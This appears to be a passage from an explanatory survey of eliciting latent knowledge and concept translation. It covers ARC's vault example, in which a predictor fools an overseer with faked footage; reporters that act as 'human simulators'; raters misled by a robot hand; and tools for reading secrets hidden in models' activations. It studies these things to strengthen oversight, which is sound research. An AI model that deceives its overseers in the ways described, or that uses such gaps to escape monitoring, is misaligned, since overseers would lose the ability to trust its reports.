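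Quine's alternative interpretations all give the same answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?", because the facts that make one true also make the others true. A direct translator and a human simulator, by contrast, give opposite answers when a thief has faked the footage, and the owner could find out which is right by opening the vault. Quine's alternatives would remain even if we had all the evidence, whereas ARC's problem arises because the overseer has only some of it. Quine's argument counts against the hope that only one map between two models is correct, but the diamond's owner doesn't need a unique map.

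### A goal defined by carbon atoms

An overseer whose terms fit badly can ask another question, but an agent with a fixed goal has to act on whatever the goal's terms turn out to mean. Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser shows how this can go wrong even with a goal that seems precise. On Arbital, he defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. He gives the agent unlimited computing power, so that any failure comes from the goal and not from a lack of intelligence.

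Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build an agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. Each atom in its model has a number for its type, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bound to it. The agent's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

They then run the agent in our universe, where atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and continue making diamonds. But this agent can consider only atomic universes, so it looks for the simplest one that explains the results of quantum experiments. The best candidate contains an enormous computer, built of simple atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to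 make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what the agent would do in our universe.

Allowing the agent to consider quantum universes wouldn't help if its goal still counted only type-6 atoms. Suppose it gives a probability $p$ to the atomic universe with the giant computer, and expects action $a$ to produce $D(a)$ diamonds there. It finds no type-6 atoms in any quantum universe, so the expected amount of diamond is

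$$\mathbb{E}[\text{diamond} \mid a] = p\,D(a) + (1-p) \times 0 = p\,D(a).$$

The same action maximises this amount whether $p$ is a half or $10^{-30}$. The agent could be almost certain that it lived in a quantum universe and still choose its actions based on their effects in the other universe.

The programmers could write the goal in terms of modern physics, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet discover something more fundamental. A realistic agent would probably run into trouble long before it discovered any new physics. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

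Yudkowsky calls the missing step "utility rebinding". He knew of no formula for it, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Rebinding is difficult partly because it can require a choice about values. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons and is radioactive. A sculptor and a jeweller's customer might disagree about whether it should count as carbon. The agent could ask its programmers, but it may be unable to find them if its definition of a programmer also refers to carbon atoms.

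### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposed a way to carry an agent's goal over to a new model automatically. Let $O_0$ be the agent's old model and $O_1$ the new one. The goal is a function $U$ that gives a value to each state of $O_0$ but isn't defined on the states of $O_1$. If $\phi$ maps each state of $O_1$ to states of $O_0$, the agent can value a new state by translating it into the old model and applying $U$ there. The new goal is $U \circ \phi$.

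The map $\phi$ has the same role as $c$ in Christiano's formal model, and de Blanc's contribution is a rule for choosing it. He considers models with a finite number of states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The rule looks for a map $\phi$ and a map in the other direction, $\phi^{-1}$, that make each model as good as possible at simulating the other. It minimises

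$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}\big).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, summed over the columns of the matrices. The first term compares predicting an action's result directly in the new model with translating the current state into the old model, predicting there, and translating the result back. The second term compares the sensor readings from a state with those from its translation. The last two terms repeat these comparisons with the models reversed. The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which would give the matrices incompatible sizes, so the version here follows the paper's verbal description.

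De Blanc tested the rule on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten computer searches, each from a random starting point, matched each new end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. As one would hope, the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

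Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. With de Blanc's map, the five new squares would have values of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent would go to the fourth. This is correct if the programmer wanted it to stand one step from the right-hand end. But the old third square was also two steps from the left-hand end, and a programmer who chose it for that reason would want the new third square. The method is limited here because the two models don't contain the information needed to decide between these interpretations.

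The method would be more dangerous in the vault. Suppose the owner's model has only two states, "safe", in which the camera shows a diamond, and "stolen", in which it shows an empty pedestal. The new model has a third, in which a thief has taken the diamond and the camera plays a recording of it. If $\phi$ translated this state as "stolen", the old model would predict an empty pedestal with certainty, and the penalty for the wrong prediction would be infinite. The rule therefore translates it as "safe", and the agent values the recording as highly as the diamond. An old model with a state for false footage might avoid this mistake, but the owner would have to think of that possibility in advance.

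De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. He presents it as a way to start work on the problem, and asks how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Would a guaranteed method prove too much?

The corridor and carbon-14 examples both suggest that how a concept extends to new cases can depend on what someone wants it for. This idea is part of one argument that no automatic method could safely extend an overseer's concepts from a limited set of easy examples. The argument is about a method that guarantees its reporter will never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and will correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set that people labelled.

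If such a method existed, we could add the newly answered cases to the easy set and run the method again on a new predictor. Each round would add at least one more correct "yes". If we could always find a predictor with the right information in its calculations, the process would stop only after answering every case. It would then have extended the concept from labels on simple factual questions to situations that nobody had thought about.

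Suppose a plan for robotic surgery would turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs would work, but it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. An owner who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules might ask only whether the dog would be healthy. Mirror-imaging a diamond would do no harm. To know that the change matters for the dog but not the diamond, a reporter would need to know what people value in each. Since the labels contain no information about values, the argument's proponents conclude that such a method is impossible, though they acknowledge that they don't have a formal proof.

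One reply is that no real method would be perfectly safe, and errors would build up. If each round had an independent 0.1% chance of adding a wrong answer, the chance of completing 1,000 rounds without an error would be $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Repetition also can't create evidence, so the final reporter couldn't know more than someone who had drawn every possible conclusion from the original data. The proponents agree, and intended the repeated process as a reason to doubt the guarantees, not as a method to use.

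The process might also continue forever without making much progress. For example, a reporter that decides whether essays are about astrology might handle only essays below a certain length. In each round, it could learn to handle essays that are one character longer, but only if the extra character is a blank space at the end. It would improve every round without ever learning to judge longer essays that contain more words. To rule this out, the argument has to assume that a suitable predictor always exists for the remaining cases, and it relies mostly on this assumption.

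The reply most relevant to ARC is that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could say that a case is ambiguous, and the overseer could then choose a plan with clear results. The proponents respond that recognising ambiguous cases also requires knowledge of human values, as the dog and the diamond show. That's fair, but the reporter may have sources of information other than the labels. An AI that understands words as well as ARC assumes would probably know that someone who asks about a dog's health doesn't want it to starve. The argument is therefore a good reason not to expect a guarantee from the labels alone, but it doesn't show that a reporter with access to everything the predictor has learned must fail.

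### Dangers the overseer has no question for

The dog's owner could have discovered the problem by asking whether the dog would be alive in a month. Narrow elicitation can deal with many dangers this way, because an overseer doesn't need to understand a threat to ask about its results. This works only if the overseer would recognise the results as harmful and the predictor looks far enough ahead. A beginner who asks only about material can get a true answer at every move and still end up in a lost position. Bob's tiny machines are a worse case. If they gradually changed what he wanted, each answer of "randomness" could be acceptable on its own under ARC's rule, and Bob would eventually say that all was well.

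Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation wouldn't detect this, but they still think there is a good chance that it is enough, because people don't have to decide today what the distant future should be like. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can answer the harder questions later. ARC sketches a way to turn this into a goal. You use narrow elicitation to find out what would happen to you over the next 24 hours under various plans, and choose the future version of yourself that you would most trust to make decisions. That version chooses a successor in the same way, and so on. The AI then picks the action that it predicts the last version in the chain would prefer.

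Small errors could accumulate along the chain, but ARC points out that people depend on their future selves in this way even without AI. Deliberate manipulation is a more serious threat. ARC imagines a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world and shows you a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your life to making them. Nothing in between would look wrong to you, so no question about those years would reveal the problem.

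ARC proposes comparing the future the marketer chose with others that looked equally good in advance. Before you saw the advertisement, you had no reason to prefer it to a thousand others. If 999 of them would have left you indifferent to paperclips, the AI should give little weight to the one that didn't. This would protect you even if nobody understood how the advertisement worked or noticed that it was manipulative.

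But an unusual result isn't always a sign of manipulation. Suppose people can think clearly only in air very close to the normal mixture, and most other mixtures would slowly drive them mad. In a comparison across many possible atmospheres, sanity would then be the exception. ARC would add a preference for conditions like those people are adapted to. This seems sensible, but the AI must then judge which changes to people's surroundings could affect their thinking, which is a much broader task than answering the overseer's questions.

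The comparison also requires the AI to work out what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently. An AI that chooses its own plans already considers the results of its alternatives, but it may have no similar list of someone else's options. ARC hopes the AI could do this with the same general reasoning it uses to predict a clever opponent, and describes this as plausible but far from certain. It says this part of the plan could remain an open problem even if someone solved narrow elicitation.

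## An AI that thinks in quantum fields: does a short translation exist?

ARC's answers to badly fitting questions assume that some translation exists and is short enough to use. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, shows how this assumption might fail by imagining an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields, which physicists treat as more basic than particles. The AI's model includes everything people are made of, and it can predict what they will do and say, but no step in its reasoning uses the concept of a person. To instruct it "don't hurt anyone", someone would have to describe a person and an injury in terms of fields.

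Wentworth doesn't expect a real AI to work like this, and the calculation would be far too large. His point is that an AI could predict people very well without using their concepts.

Wentworth argues that an AI could hold a conversation without being able to think in human terms, so conversing with people does not show that it could do the translation itself. It could simulate what would happen if its loudspeaker made various sounds, then make the sounds with the best results. It could also pass an exam by predicting which answers the grader will mark as correct, without considering what the questions mean. ARC would call such an AI a human simulator.

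Such an AI might still be useful, because people could ask it what they would count as an injury. Critics worry about cases where there is nobody to predict. Suppose training rewards the AI for matching a philosopher's judgements, and it learns to predict the sound waves in one corner of the philosopher's study. When the philosopher leaves the room, the AI still predicts the sound waves accurately, but they no longer have anything to do with philosophy.

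Others in the same discussion think this is unlikely. To predict a book, the AI must repeatedly work out an author's next word, so training would test that skill thoroughly, and an AI that can simulate a philosopher can do so when the real one is away. This is a good reply if the simulated philosopher would give the right answer rather than be fooled, as the diamond's owner was by the false footage.

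### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to one assumption, the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post arguing against the hypothesis, describes abstractions as fairly simple summaries that capture the information relevant for prediction. According to the hypothesis, some of these are "natural", meaning we should expect many different kinds of mind to arrive at them. If Wentworth is right, most human concepts have a faithful translation into a powerful AI's terms that isn't extremely long.

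Wentworth takes Yudkowsky to reject this. In the most extreme version of the view, the translation would be too long to fit inside the AI. In the version Wentworth considers more realistic, it would fit, but developers would need very high precision to instil it. For example, if training gets each bit right with probability 0.9999 and every bit matters, a 1,000-bit translation comes out perfectly about 90% of the time, but the chance for a million-bit translation is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

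Wentworth thinks that if natural abstraction basically fails, an AI can't reliably follow instructions, because it can't represent what they mean. In that case, he thinks, researchers studying the inner workings of networks would find only weak correlations, and a 99% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

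Yudkowsky's own statements vary more than this summary suggests. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he called such a system "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Replying to Wentworth's post, he wrote that an AI's concepts would probably have noticeable similarities to ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, and that he wouldn't be surprised if the AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works.

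Some concepts depend on the thinker and not only on the environment. Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing like human effort, and it might sort problems by how well seven kinds of method work on them, with no general idea of difficulty. Yudkowsky thinks that human values and corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, also depend on the thinker. The concepts that matter most to an overseer might therefore be the hardest to translate, even if the concepts of physics are easy.

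Another participant replied that an AI that predicts people has to model their minds too. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them, so the AI would probably represent human values somewhere, whether or not it shared them. Wentworth later agreed that an AI wouldn't use the concept "easy to understand" the way people do, but he argued that the first tasks he would give it are in science and engineering and need few such concepts.

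Yudkowsky also doubts that developers could reliably train an AI to pursue a chosen goal, even if a reasonably short translation existed. He guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this than about whether such a translation exists. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect ordinary training to reliably produce a chosen goal either.

### Why different observers would find temperature

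Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* gives a physical reason to expect shared concepts. In a box of gas, every collision between molecules magnifies uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision made an error ten times larger, an error in the thirtieth decimal place would reach the first after 29 collisions, and a molecule of ordinary air collides billions of times a second. An observer's knowledge of individual molecules therefore very soon becomes useless for predicting them.

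The exceptions are quantities that collisions don't change, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. Wentworth argues that these contain everything useful for predicting the gas after a short time, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. A superintelligence would start with better measurements, but any error in them would grow in the same way.

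Temperature also has a short translation from the more detailed description. For a gas of $N$ single atoms, each with mass $m$ and velocity $v_i$, it is

$$T = \frac{m}{3kN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |v_i|^2,$$

where $k$ is a physical constant. A litre of helium at ordinary pressure and 0°C contains about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ atoms, but like the chequerboard of a million cells, it needs only a one-line rule. Nobody has a comparable formula for a person or an injury.

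### Two conditions for a shared concept

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) try to say exactly when a concept in one model must be available in another. They consider latent variables, or latents, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin, which an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

Suppose the observations come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is "natural" if it meets two conditions. First, it must explain every connection between the parts, so that they are independent once its value is known:

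$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Second, each part alone must be enough to work out its value:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell call these conditions mediation and redundancy. With only two parts, redundancy means that you can recover $\Lambda$ from either part alone.

Suppose a coin's bias could be anything from always tails to always heads, with every value equally likely. The chance of heads is 1/2 before any flips and rises to 2/3 after one head, because the coin now seems more likely to favour heads. But if you already know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the chance of heads on the next flip is 0.7 whatever the earlier results were. The bias therefore satisfies the first condition exactly.

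Whether it satisfies the second depends on how you divide the flips. You can't tell from a single head whether the bias is 60% or 90%. But if the bias is 70%, a batch of 1,000 flips will usually contain between 670 and 730 heads, so two such batches will usually give nearly the same estimate. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about 1,000 rolls of a biased die. Any 999 rolls give about the same estimate of the bias, but the mathematics works better if you treat the first 500 and the last 500 as two large parts.

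### When one agent's concept must be in another's model

Let $\Lambda_H$ be a latent in the overseer's model and $\Lambda_{AI}$ a latent in the AI's. The theorem assumes that both models assign the same probabilities to the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that these observations are independent given either latent. The overseer can then be certain that $\Lambda_H$ is a function of $\Lambda_{AI}$, whatever latent the AI uses, if and only if $\Lambda_H$ is natural.

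In one direction, the argument starts from the fact that $\Lambda_{AI}$ explains every connection between the two batches. $\Lambda_{AI}$ must therefore contain anything that both batches reveal. If each batch alone reveals $\Lambda_H$, then $\Lambda_{AI}$ must determine $\Lambda_H$.

For the other direction, Wentworth and Lorell point out that the AI could use an unhelpful latent, such as a complete record of the first batch. This trivially satisfies the independence condition, because once you know the whole first batch, the second adds no information about it. To be certain of a translation, the overseer therefore needs a concept that can be worked out from the first batch alone. The AI could equally have recorded the second batch, so the concept must also be recoverable from the second batch alone.

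A concept can fail this test by including too much. If the overseer's latent consisted of the coin's bias and the result of the first flip, it would still make the batches independent, but the second batch couldn't reveal the first flip. An AI that represented only the bias would lack the information to reconstruct that latent.

The theorem also tolerates some error in the two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which one agent cares only about whether a batch of 1,000 flips is mostly heads. They measure uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty and a certain result has 0. After you see one batch, your average uncertainty about whether the other is mostly heads is 0.058 bits. The two batches differ on this only about 2% of the time, nearly always because the coin is close to fair.

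The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether the first batch was mostly heads. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. A rough concept like "mostly heads" can therefore be translated with little loss into a model that uses a more precise concept.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but puts no limit on its length. The complete state of the quantum fields already determines the temperature of every gas, so the theorem adds little in that case. Yudkowsky could accept the theorem and still believe that the translations of important concepts are too long to use.

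Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system that can pass only a limited amount of information from one stage of its calculation to the next should tend to compute natural latents, because a natural latent contains the least information that still makes the parts independent. If the AI already has a variable for temperature, translating the word "temperature" takes one line. The argument seems plausible for real networks, but it isn't part of the theorem, and it wouldn't apply to an AI with enough computing power to track every field. Wentworth's 2025 update lists how such information is naturally represented as an unsolved problem.

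The assumption that both models make the same predictions is a more serious limitation for oversight. Let $X_1$ be the vault's footage from the first half of the night and $X_2$ the footage from the second half. If the camera may be showing a recording, neither half reveals whether the real diamond is there, but each reveals whether the screen shows a diamond. Whether the screen shows a diamond is therefore the better candidate for a natural latent.

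The owner could add scales under the pedestal and let $X_1$ be the footage and $X_2$ the weight. The real diamond would then explain why the footage and the weight normally agree. But if the AI knows that a thief has corrupted the camera, it expects the scales to read zero, while the owner expects them to show the diamond's weight. Their models no longer agree about the observations, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the case where the owner most needs one.

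The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, as the coin flips show. Critics of natural abstraction raise a similar difficulty about physics. Temperature becomes a useful summary of a gas only after someone chooses how coarsely to describe the gas, and these critics argue that another observer could choose differently. According to Wentworth's argument, collisions limit that choice for an ordinary gas, but it is less clear what would limit it for a company or a friendship.

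Some sets of observations have no natural latent, and many human concepts may not be natural latents. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* doubts that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" are as natural for AIs as they are for people. Another critic's example is "contamination". Nobody says that a pinch of delicious salt has contaminated the chips, because the word implies that the addition is bad. An AI could identify the salt by chemistry, but it would need to know something about the eater to judge whether "contamination" applies.

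A fact that leaves only one trace also fails the second condition, however simple the fact is. If a single fingerprint is the only evidence of who opened the vault, nothing else in the world shows who did. An AI might well represent the fact anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

If many minds find the same abstractions, networks with different designs should represent the world in similar ways. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 paper by Huh, Cheung and colleagues as evidence that modern networks largely do. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we see is a projection of a deeper reality.

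Two networks can share a structure even if their activations look quite different. Imagine that each has only two activations, with the following values for three words:

| Word | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Wolf | (1, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Car | (5, 0) | (2, 7) |

In both networks, "dog" is 1 unit from "wolf" and 5 from "car", and "wolf" is 4 from "car". Rotating network A's points a quarter turn and shifting them gives network B's. Someone could discover this from the distances alone, without knowing what any of the points stood for. They would then have a short translation between the two networks, but not one into human terms.

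Wentworth and Lorell mention other signs of convergence. Researchers can merge parts of different networks and still get one that works, and many networks contain structure that people recognise. People also seem to share concepts before they share words, because a baby can learn a new word from a few examples. That would be very hard if the baby had to consider every group of things the word might mean.

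This is good evidence that humans and existing networks share many concepts, but much weaker evidence that a more capable AI would share them. Existing networks learn mostly from photographs, text and computer code that people produced. People chose what to photograph and wrote about it in their own terms. Two networks may both have a concept of dogs because dogs are a natural category, or because both learned from people who already had the word.

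Agreement between two networks may be only weak evidence that a concept is natural. Suppose, for illustration, that two networks have a 95% chance of both acquiring a concept if it is natural, and a 90% chance if it is merely common in human writing. Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely, then saw both networks acquire the concept, should raise the probability that it is natural from 50% to only about 51%. Human data also won't contain a word for a concept that people lack, so agreement about dogs is little guide to whether two networks would both find such a concept.

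Researchers are also more likely to notice familiar features. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues reported that several vision networks had developed similar detectors for edges and curves, though they called the evidence anecdotal. Edge detectors are an efficient way to describe almost any photograph, so different networks could be expected to learn them. The same line of research also found a unit that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such mixed units are harder to match between networks, and leaving them out of a comparison would exaggerate how similar the networks are.

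The human chess concepts found in AlphaZero are better evidence in one respect, because AlphaZero learned without human games. But chess is a small domain with fixed rules, and researchers could probe only for concepts that people had already labelled. Yudkowsky, too, now expects AIs to share many concepts about the outside world. Looking for concepts like "easy to understand" in a system that hadn't learned from human writing could provide evidence for one side over the other.

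Wentworth's plan includes a partial version of this test. He wants to train networks of different designs on images or video of physical systems, then see which structures appear in all of them. He describes this side of the work as wide open. The experiment could show whether the networks share ways of representing objects and events, but it would reveal less about values unless the networks also had to predict or interact with people.

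One participant in the quantum-field discussion expects an AI system that learns from human writing to develop a good translation between its own concepts and English, because it needs one to predict English text. If so, developers could benefit from a short translation even if the concepts weren't natural. But learning to predict what people write also gives the system the means to become a human simulator, so fluent English doesn't show whether it is translating its own concepts or predicting what a person would say.

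### Inferring what an overseer values from mistaken ratings

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses a translation differently. The overseer only rates what the AI appears to have done, without receiving the translation or querying it, and the method tries to infer what the overseer values even when appearances are misleading.

In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it had succeeded, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what these people believed could instead treat their approval as approval of grasping the ball, which they thought they had seen.

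Lang and Forré assume that a person values events according to their features, such as whether a piece of code is valid. Let $\lambda_j(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $j$ is present in an event $\xi$, and let $R_j$ be how much the person values it. Then the true worth of the event is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_j \lambda_j(\xi) R_j.$$

The person sees only an observation $o$ and forms a belief $\epsilon_j(o)$ about each feature, so the rating is

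$$G_O(o) = \sum_j \epsilon_j(o) R_j.$$

The table below uses the features and beliefs from one of their examples, in which someone evaluates pieces of code. The ratings are invented. They are what a person would give if they valued a security flaw at −5, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3. A developer would know the ratings but not these four values.

| Code | Security flaw | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
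|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The feature columns show what the evaluator believes. Code 5 contains a security flaw that the evaluator missed. If the developer trained an AI on the rating of 3 without allowing for this mistake, the AI could learn that such flaws are harmless.

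A developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can do better. The rating of code 5 shows that validity is worth 3. Code 2 then shows that a syntax error is worth −2, code 3 that simplicity is worth 1, and code 1 that a security flaw is worth −5. The true worth of code 5 is therefore 3 − 5 = −2, although the evaluator gave it 3.

Without code 1, the evaluator would never have noticed a security flaw, and the ratings would fit any value for one, even a positive one. Lang and Forré give a general condition that rules this out. The ratings are sufficient if the real features of every possible event can be written as a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believed were present in some observation:

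$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_o Z_{\xi o}\, \epsilon(o).$$

They call a model of the evaluator complete if the ratings leave no ambiguity about the value of any event. The evaluator doesn't have to understand every event, but must recognise each feature that matters in at least some events. In the vault example, the owner could show how bad it is to lose the diamond by rating a theft that happens in plain view. The developer could then apply that value to a theft hidden by false footage, even though the owner would have rated that theft highly.

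Prior knowledge about values can make up for some missing observations. In another of their examples, a hand can press a button in a grid of four squares, and an evaluator watching from below can't tell whether the hand and button are in the upper or lower row. Someone who thought a press might be good in one row and bad in the other couldn't learn this from the ratings, because the two values could cancel out. The ambiguity disappears if the developer assumes that the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation.

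In practice, no developer has a complete list of an evaluator's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré ask when another model can replace the true one. A replacement "covers" the true model if, for every set of values the evaluator might have, it can reproduce the worth of every event and the rating of every observation. If the replacement is also complete, any values in it that fit the ratings give the correct worth for every event.

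A large AI model could supply the replacement. Let $\hat{\lambda}(\xi)$ be its activations when it processes what really happened, and $\hat{\epsilon}(o)$ the activations that represent how the evaluator would understand the observation. The replacement covers the true model if a single linear map $\Psi$ translates both:

$$\Psi\hat{\lambda}(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \quad \text{and} \quad \Psi\hat{\epsilon}(o) = \epsilon(o).$$

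The method requires $\Psi$ to exist, but nobody has to find it. The developer fits a linear probe that predicts the evaluator's ratings from $\hat{\epsilon}(o)$, then applies the same probe to $\hat{\lambda}(\xi)$ to estimate the events' actual value. The method therefore uses a simulation of the human, but only to interpret the ratings.

Restricting the translation to a linear map limits its length. A linear map from 4,096 activations to 1,000 human features contains about 4.1 million numbers. But the restriction also rules out some short translations. The formula for temperature adds up the atoms' squared speeds, so a linear map can compute it from their kinetic energies but not from their velocities. An AI that represented the world in quantum fields would need to compute many human concepts, or something close to them, before a linear map could complete the translation.

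Lang and Forré cite research suggesting that language models represent many human concepts linearly. They call obtaining $\hat{\epsilon}$ the most speculative part of their proposal. A developer could ask the AI to consider an observation as a typical human evaluator would, or could use an earlier, less capable version of the AI, hoping it shares the evaluator's blind spots. But that version might make quite different mistakes.

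The same translation also has to work for both facts and beliefs. A network might use one direction in its activation space for "the diamond is gone" and another for "the owner thinks the diamond is gone". A probe fitted to the owner's ratings could then learn only the second direction and miss a theft the owner hadn't noticed. Lang and Forré offer no experiments but suggest testing the method first on artificial evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers already know.

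## Putting a language model's activations into English

Lang and Forré's method uses its translation only to help a developer interpret ratings, and nobody reads the translation itself. Since 2024, other researchers have built tools in which one language model describes another's activations in words people can read. ARC calls the describing model a reporter, and the model it describes is the target.

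Such tools matter most when a model's own words don't reliably show what it is doing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A reporter could help if it translates the activations rather than writing what a reader would expect.

### Training a reporter

One early tool, Patchscopes, needs no training. A researcher takes an activation vector, which is the list of activations for one token at one layer. The researcher then inserts it into a second copy of the model, in the middle of a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The copy's continuation serves as the translation.

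LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a second model, the reporter, to answer questions about the target model's activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it, an off-the-shelf language model writes a prompt that gives the target some attribute, such as a persona or a goal, along with a question about the attribute and the right answer. The reporter receives the target's activations and the question, and learns to produce the answer. For example, it might learn to answer "Formal and professional" when asked about the assistant's tone.

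Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained reporters on a wider range of material. They kept the LatentQA questions and added yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this statement true?", from seven existing datasets. They also gave the reporter the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and had it predict up to 20 tokens just before or after them. Any text can supply examples for this prediction task, because the text contains the answer. The full training set had about a million examples.

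The reporter's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector. If $h_i$ is the reporter's own activation vector at a placeholder and $v_i$ is the target's, the researchers replace $h_i$ with

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

Suppose $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ is $(3, 4)$. The formula adds $(6, 8)$ to $h_i$. It would add the same vector if $v_i$ were $(30, 40)$, so the reporter receives the direction of the target's activations but not their size.

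Karvonen and colleagues tested the reporter on 20 models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The reporter had not been trained on activations from any model with a secret. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On models that secretly obeyed encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. For one of the three kinds of secret they tested, however, a method that ignored activations did better than the reporter. That method starts a user's message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish it.

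Even in the 21% result, nearly four out of five guesses were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the reporter often guesses incorrectly, and that it answers anyway because nobody trained it to express uncertainty. An overseer who didn't already know the secret couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one by its tone.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

A reporter can answer correctly without translating the model's activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, whether reporters reveal "privileged" information, meaning information available from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs.

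They started with questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate reporters, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. A LatentQA reporter for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, answered 64% of these correctly on average. Llama scored the same when it read the original text and the question, without any activations. For another model, Ministral 8B, reading the text scored 68% and the reporter scored 61%. Patchscopes scored 38% for Llama and 27% for Ministral.

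This shows that the questions can be answered without activations, but it doesn't show how a reporter that receives only activations answers them. The reporter might be recovering the input text. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations. It reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005" when given a single token's activations, and reproduced the phrase exactly when given the activations for every token. A model that answered from these full reconstructions alone again averaged 64%.

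The most informative test used facts that only the target had learnt. Li and colleagues invented people with a home country and five favourite things, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, the facts fitted the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In another, they shuffled the facts among the people, so Aziz came from France and liked skiing. In a third, both names and facts were fantasy, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who played zephyrball. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama. "Text only" means the model read the question and the name without activations.

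| Attribute | Text only, typical facts | Reporter, typical facts | Reporter, shuffled facts | Reporter, fantasy facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 36 | 72 | 3 | 0 |
| Food | 13 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Drink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Music | 9 | 33 | 6 | 0 |
| Sport | 22 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| Board game | 11 | 42 | 1 | 0 |

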